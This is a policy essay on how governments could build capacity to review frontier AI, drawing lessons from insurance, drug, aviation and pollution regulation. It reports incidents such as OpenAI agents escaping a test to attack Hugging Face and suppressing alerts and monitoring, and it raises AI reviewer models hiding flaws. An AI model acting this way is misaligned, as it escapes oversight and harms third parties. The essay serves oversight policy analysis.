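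State AI laws may not last in their present form. Trump ordered the Justice Department in 2025 to challenge those that it considered too burdensome. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that by June 2026 there was no sign that the administration had sued a state, and that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

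### A voluntary review with secret standards

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

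The administration had considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq. A shorter window requires more testers to work at the same time. If ten developers each offered four models a year, and each model took the full 30 days, the government would be testing about three models at once on average (40 × 30 / 365 ≈ 3.3). Companies often release models within weeks of their rivals, so it could easily be testing six at once. A team of 40 would then have fewer than seven people for each model.

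The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have to build the tests. It also warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find a problem.

The NSA has far more technical staff than CAISI and is well qualified to judge cyberattacks, but the order gives it no similar role for biological weapons or for models that evade their developer's control. CAISI covers some of these other risks through voluntary agreements. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the major developers have agreed to let it test models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

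The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that no outsider could catch a mistake. Florida's hurricane commission, by contrast, publishes its standards before it reviews a model. The NSA has a better reason for secrecy, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a published cyber test, and an attacker could learn from it. But this is a stronger argument for hiding the test questions than for hiding how the process works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August and still hadn't published it on 10 September.

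On 29 September, the White House and six companies agreed on a separate pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The pact is still nonbinding, but the parties set its first deadlines in early December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and meet further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

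A company can hire an auditor in four weeks if it already knows whom it wants. The auditor will depend on the company it is checking for money and probably for access. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

### Blocking a model after release

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to restrict two Anthropic models without a new licensing law. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular product. Anthropic needed a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented.

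The letter required a licence only for foreign access, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), probably because it could not quickly establish every user's nationality. The licence requirement therefore had almost the same effect as a ban.

Commerce then allowed access for some trusted partners, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

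This passes the test of effect more decisively than anything CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. It is much harder to say whether the government found a material fault, because it didn't publish the letter or its evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether it had found a new danger, misjudged an old one or wanted leverage over a company it was already in dispute with. They also can't tell what Anthropic changed in return. Commerce may have had good technical advice, but CAISI did not play a central role.

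The executive order did not prevent any of this. It says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Mondaq suggested that the voluntary review might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses could face national security scrutiny. Since June, developers have had an obvious reason to cooperate. An insurer subject to a prior approval law at least knows the standard and the deadline, and can ask for a hearing.

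Members of Congress have proposed putting powers like these into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, which Hashim thought would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally.

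That would cover the weeks or months when staff use a model before the public sees it, but it would need many more evaluators than CAISSI can now afford. Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Hashim criticised this as far too slow, though the delay would give the regulator time to recruit. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. None of the three bills had passed by early December.

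### California sues OpenAI

An attorney general can act without any AI approval law if a company has already done harm or misled the public. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California began investigating and sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September. The state sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack.

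Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is relying on its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI. The state says that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

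One allegation suggests that legal power can greatly increase the information a government gets. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A lawyer with no training in machine learning can compare those figures, much as a generalist can compare a filed rating factor with the one in the rating manual.

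Foreseeability is a harder question. The state will have to show what OpenAI knew, which safeguards were available and whether they would have stopped the agents. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If competitors had similar failures with similar precautions, that might help OpenAI argue that its conduct was normal, but it might equally show that the whole industry was careless.

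The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also used OpenAI's own publications against it, including a report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may decide to publish less as a result. Mandatory disclosure would weaken that incentive, because companies could no longer avoid trouble by staying silent. However, SB 53's definition of an incident may be too narrow to cover many of the 80.

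The fines could be very small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 54 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be $270,000 (54 × 2 × $2,500), a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for every Californian who had relied on a misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars.

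The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a court to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order could do more than a fine to prevent another attack. But if OpenAI says its new test environment is properly isolated, the judge will need someone outside the company who can check that claim.

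## Which ways of adding review capacity have worked, and would they work for frontier AI?

A government short of reviewers can hire more, let the applicant do some of the checking, license outside evaluators, share tests with other governments, or give its staff AI tools. Insurance departments already use the NAIC's shared team and outside consultants. Regulators of health insurance, drugs, aircraft and pollution have tried most of the other methods, some for decades, so there is evidence on how each works and fails.

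### Money for staff

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set aside $250 million over five years to help states review health insurance rates. The Department of Health and Human Services began with grants of $1 million each to 45 states and Washington, D.C. The Government Accountability Office then surveyed the states and reported in *Private Health Insurance* (2011) that 20 had hired staff or outside actuaries and consultants. Illinois was hiring two actuaries. Louisiana, which had not reviewed most rate filings because it had no power to approve or refuse them, paid an actuary to help design a review process.

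According to the *California Rate Review Grants Award List* from CMS, which ran the grant programme, California's insurance department created four positions with its first grant and hired one actuary with its second. The department also planned to give consumer groups $75,000 a year to read filings and comment on them, which would add a second review at low cost.

Many states struggled to spend the money. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2013) found that HHS had awarded about $159 million by March 2013, but states had drawn only $42.3 million (27%). Some of the rest was for later work, so the first round of grants is better evidence. In that round, 25 states returned some or all of their grants, a total of $13.6 million, or about 30% of what HHS had awarded. Three had left the programme, and the other 22 had finished their projects with money left over. It is hard to hire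 a permanent actuary with a temporary grant, because the state has to find the money for her salary once the grant ends.

It is unclear how much the reviews improved. Inside Health Policy reported that, according to HHS, consumers saved $1 billion in a year because final rates were lower than insurers had requested. Insurers can pad their requests, so part of that saving may not be real. GAO described in a 2013 report how states spent the grants, but it did not test whether their reviewers found more faults or worked faster.

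Under the programme, HHS also reviewed large rate increases itself if a state lacked the staff or legal authority to do so properly, according to CMS's *Review of Insurance Rates*. This may have mattered more to the weakest states.

Drug user fees are much better evidence that money can buy capacity. Under a 1992 law, a company pays the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when it applies for approval of a drug, whether or not the FDA approves it. The agency commits to finishing most reviews by a deadline. The FDA's drug review staff grew from 1,277 full-time equivalents in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004. A 2002 GAO report found that the median approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

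Unlike the state grants, the fees were recurring, so the FDA could offer permanent jobs. Congress also made the fees conditional on its own funding for the agency staying above a set level, which stopped it from replacing public money with industry money.

The usual objection is that the FDA now depends on the companies it regulates. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs, and the law authorizing them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its deadlines and spending plans with the industry. For the first ten years, the law also restricted the fees to reviews before approval, so the FDA could use them to hire people to approve drugs faster but not to watch for harm afterwards.

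The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.10% in the eight years before the law to 3.47% in the eight years after it. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found more safety withdrawals and serious new warnings among drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, though FDA staff disputed the paper's data. If the finding is right, it is a stronger argument against rigid deadlines than against fees, which makes it relevant to insurance departments with a 30-day deemer.

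Frontier AI developers could easily afford such fees. At $1 million per safety case, 40 cases a year would bring in $40 million, four times the current budget of the US government's AI testing centre. The FDA charges over $4 million for a full drug application.

Dependence on fees would be a bigger problem for an AI regulator because there are so few developers. The FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, while an AI regulator with ten fee payers would lose a tenth of its income if one of them stopped submitting models. Congress could reduce this risk by charging every large developer an annual levy, whether or not it submits a model, and letting the regulator keep a reserve. Congress would also have to raise pay. Even with fee money, the FDA needed special authority from Congress in 2016 to offer scientists higher salaries. The agency also took 12 years to double its review staff,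 which is a very long time given how fast AI changes.

### Letting the applicant do the checking

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. They stay on the company's payroll, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA. The agency decides which findings to delegate and makes the rest itself.

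This arrangement draws on the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best, and lets the FAA save its own specialists for the hardest questions. US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed many passengers. This record strongly suggests that delegation doesn't always fail, but it doesn't prove that delegation is safe, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control deserve much of the credit.

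The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented failure. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing also increased how far the software could move the tail's stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

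The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about Boeing's MCAS software to judge the company's plans for certifying it. Boeing's documents did not treat the software as one complete system, and the FAA did not fully know how it had changed. The FAA had delegated much of the work before it understood what was new.

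Investigators also found problems with the people doing the delegated work. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 authorised Boeing employees. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to a House committee's final report in September 2020. At least four of the authorised employees knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

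Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves authorised employees individually, and has to examine new safety-critical features itself before it delegates findings about them. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees.

In an AI version, the government might authorise members of a developer's safety team to run tests and certify the results. It would gain many skilled testers at no cost. But most of a new airliner consists of systems that engineers have understood for decades, while a frontier model's riskiest abilities are often its newest. If the government followed Congress's rule and kept the novel questions for itself, it would still have to do most of the work that needs experts.

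The government could still delegate routine work, such as repeating established tests after each update or keeping incident logs. The developer would have to report any change made to the model after a test, and the government would need enough experts to recognise which changes matter. Otherwise it could approve one version of a model while the company used a more capable one, much as the FAA accepted MCAS without understanding how powerful it had become. The authorised staff would also need to be able to report directly to the government and be protected from dismissal for doing so.

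### Licensing outside evaluators

Belfield (2024) suggested that independent assessors could review a frontier AI developer's risk assessment before a large training run, and that third-party auditors could carry out mandatory assessments. Regulators might eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a release. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) went further, proposing that the government license private regulators, set the results they must achieve, and require AI companies to buy the services of one of them.

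A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. As first drafted, it gave developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. The defence would have encouraged companies to join a voluntary scheme, but it would also have made a bad certificate more harmful, since an injured person might lose a claim because of it.

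A licence can exclude evaluators who lack skill or have obvious conflicts of interest. But developers can still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. An experiment in India shows how much this can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. When the researchers had the same kind of plants measured independently, the figure was 59%.

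For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, but not their technical skills.

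The companies in the White House's Joint Commitment are due to hire their own safety auditors by 31 December, which is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. A government could instead collect the fees and assign the evaluators. Random assignment would help less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because there might be only three or four qualified evaluators and a developer could work out how to please all of them. Rechecks would be easier, since a second team with access to the model can repeat a test within days. But a recheck might not show that the first evaluator was wrong, because honest experts can disagree about a safety case in a way they can't about a pollution reading.

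An evaluator also needs access, and at present developers decide how much to give. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its misalignment case. A licence would do little to change this unless it came with a legal right to inspect models and records and to question staff. Access to staff is especially hard to guarantee, because employees who think a frank answer could get them fired will answer cautiously.

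OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers made this problem public. By 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had relayed reports that the three might have shared some material with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

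The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a very different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

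Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the three shared and what the policies said. A company has good reason to control sensitive information, and an employee can mishandle it while trying to help an evaluator. But the three also feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees also don't know what they are allowed to share.

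A licensing law could specify what employees may tell a licensed evaluator. For example, it could let them answer any question within the agreed scope of a review, require the evaluator to keep trade secrets, and send disputes to the regulator instead of the employee's manager. The developer could still argue about what the evaluator published. Florida's hurricane commission already examines trade secrets under similar precautions.

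### Sharing the work between governments

The NAIC's team only advises states. For life insurance, many states have gone further and joined the Interstate Insurance Compact, which reviews certain products once on behalf of its members. Scott Fischer, the former New York regulator, told Actuarial Review that the Compact had helped insurers get life products to market faster. Reviews of home and car insurance are harder to pool because state laws and local risks differ so much.

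Governments testing frontier AI have so far shared methods and results but not decisions. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model used for reference solved 35%. That difference of four challenges could easily be chance if the 40 are a sample of the challenges the institutes might have set. Each institute could compare its results with the other's, but neither could have delayed a release.

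Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and it has since run wider exercises. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it was given. They found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the score.

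The second exercise covered two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The teams also used an AI model to grade answers, and found they still needed people to check the grades. A government with only English-speaking testers would probably have missed both problems in most of these languages, so the exercise provided testing that no single institute could easily have bought.

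In a third exercise, published in July 2025, institutes tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. This exercise, too, mainly produced advice on testing methods. Scores depended on settings such as how many attempts an agent got, and testers had to read the agents' transcripts because a pass or fail result might not show why an agent had failed.

These exercises produced better tests in a field with few agreed methods, but they have not yet shown that sharing reviews can replace a national reviewer. The institutes mostly tested models that anyone could download, so they avoided questions about access. To share the review of an unreleased model, governments would have to agree on who may see it, how to protect the developer's secrets, and what to do if one of them thinks the model is too dangerous. The US and UK can reach such an agreement more easily than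 most countries because their security agencies already exchange secrets.

The EU could get the most from shared results because it can now demand information and restrict a model. If the British institute found a serious fault, the AI Office could use its own powers to investigate. But it would need its own staff to confirm the fault, because a developer facing a recall would challenge the evidence, and the British testers might have promised to keep that evidence confidential.

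### AI tools for reviewers

The NAIC has built an AI tool called CLARA, the Compliance Language Assistant for Regulatory Analysis, which compares insurers' policy wording with state requirements. It does not review pricing models. The NAIC released it to a small group of pilot states in August 2025. By April 2026 Arizona, Connecticut, Vermont and the Compact were testing it, and Arkansas and Washington, D.C., had signed up, according to minutes of the NAIC's *Speed to Market (D) Working Group* (2026).

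State staff add rules to CLARA one at a time, each with a description, examples and test cases, then group them into checklists. The tool marks each rule as passed or failed and gives a reason, and a reviewer makes the final decision. Dysart and Kieras (2026), two NAIC staff members, said in *Project Update* that AI can handle most checklist rules easily and that the aim is to maintain quality without hiring in proportion to the workload. They gave no error rate, so it is too early to say how well the pilot has worked.

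The job suits an AI tool because a person can check the answer quickly. If CLARA flags a policy as lacking a required cancellation clause, the reviewer can search for the clause herself. Skilled staff still have to write good rules for the tool, and the NAIC ran a two-day workshop, *CLARA in Action* (2026), to train them that October. States may have trouble finding the staff time. When the NAIC proposed to retire an old database of filing requirements, Minnesota's representative said her state didn't have the staff to move its information out.

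Reviewing a pricing model is a much harder test. For *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* (2026), Perez and Kloese, two actuaries on the NAIC's model review team, wrote a 40-page imaginary filing and planted 30 problems in it. They invented a million insurance records and added 100 meaningless variables, then kept the three with the lowest p-values and gave them names. One was labeled as whether a driver had recently bought Coldplay tickets. They justified it in the filing by claiming that buyers often make poor decisions and so have more accidents.

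Two of the three meaningless variables passed all the statistical tests, so a reviewer who looked only at p-values would have accepted them. The third, "New_Fender", referred to a guitar but could be mistaken for a car part.

Perez and Kloese gave the filing to four AI models with a prompt based on the NAIC's checklist for GLMs. They then rewrote the prompt to cover problems the models had missed, and tried again.

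| AI model | Problems found in round 1 (of 30) | Problems found in round 2 (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini, through NotebookLM | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5, then GPT-5.2 | 2 | 14 |

Even the second-round scores are below half, and they probably overstate the tools' ability, because the actuaries had improved the prompt on the same filing they then used to test it. They also switched to a newer GPT model between rounds. But AI developers have since released much stronger models, which would probably do better. There is also no human score for comparison, and a tired analyst with no training in statistics might well find fewer than 14.

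In the second round, several tools still missed that the insurer had validated its model on the data used to build it, one of the faults that Perez and Kloese ranked as most serious. DeepSeek had criticised the search for low p-values in the first round, but didn't mention it in the second, when the questions were more specific. A longer checklist can evidently make an AI model, like a person, overlook faults it would otherwise report.

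They concluded that AI probably shouldn't review a GLM but could "absolutely" assist. Their team uses it to find references, write code and extract basic information when scheduling reviews. The team can't use the NAIC's version of Microsoft Copilot on documents marked as more sensitive than public, so Copilot must be off limits for much of its work. Regulators were still considering the question in 2026, when they discussed the NAIC's research on AI review of GLMs in their training sessions (NAMIC, 2026).

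AI is already good at finding patterns across more filings than anyone could read. *Analyzing insurance product filings with artificial intelligence and large language models* (Alvarado, Quiñonez and Brown, 2024), a Milliman paper, analysed regulators' objections using over 5,000 home insurance filings in California, New York and Texas. A language model summarised the objections, software grouped similar ones, and lawyers, actuaries and former regulators checked whether the groups made sense. The most common objection in California was a request to waive the 60-day deadline. In New York, regulators often asked for proof that no customer's premium would rise by more than 25%, a limit that reflects the department's own position.

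Milliman aimed this work at insurers, who can use it to learn a department's unwritten rules and submit better filings. The NAIC similarly plans for CLARA to warn insurers of likely objections before they file. This should reduce missing exhibits, but an insurer that can run the regulator's tool as often as it likes can also keep rewording a filing until it passes. AI developers could likewise keep training a model until it passes, so a government might share its tools for checking paperwork but keep secret the ones that test for dangerous behaviour.

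Planting faults, as Perez and Kloese did, is the best available way to check a review tool, provided that someone keeps writing new filings the tool has not seen. A department also has to measure how well its reviewers find faults when they use the tool. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60% of faults, and a tool finds 50%. If she then finds 30% of the faults the tool missed, together they find 65%. If she comes to trust the tool and finds only 10% of the faults it missed, together they find 55%, which is less than she found alone.

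Reviewers of frontier AI will need such tools more than insurance departments do. Anthropic's search for security incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, which no human team could read. But the reviewer's tool will often be a frontier model too, perhaps from the company under review. If a flaw in training makes a model overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, a copy of that model will probably overlook it too. If the flaw gave the model aims of its own, the copy might even hide the problem deliberately.

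Choosing a tool from another developer helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If two AI reviewers both find no problems, that is therefore much weaker evidence than the same result from two independent reviewers.

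A regulator can at least find out when the risk arises. RegEd's *Insurance Regulatory Roundup* reports that, since 1 May 2026, Washington State has required insurers to disclose whether they used AI to prepare or review a filing and to identify the system. A government that had the same information about a safety case could use a different model to check it. It could also plant faults that the developer's own model is known to miss, and have people who have not seen any AI tool's conclusions review some of the cases.
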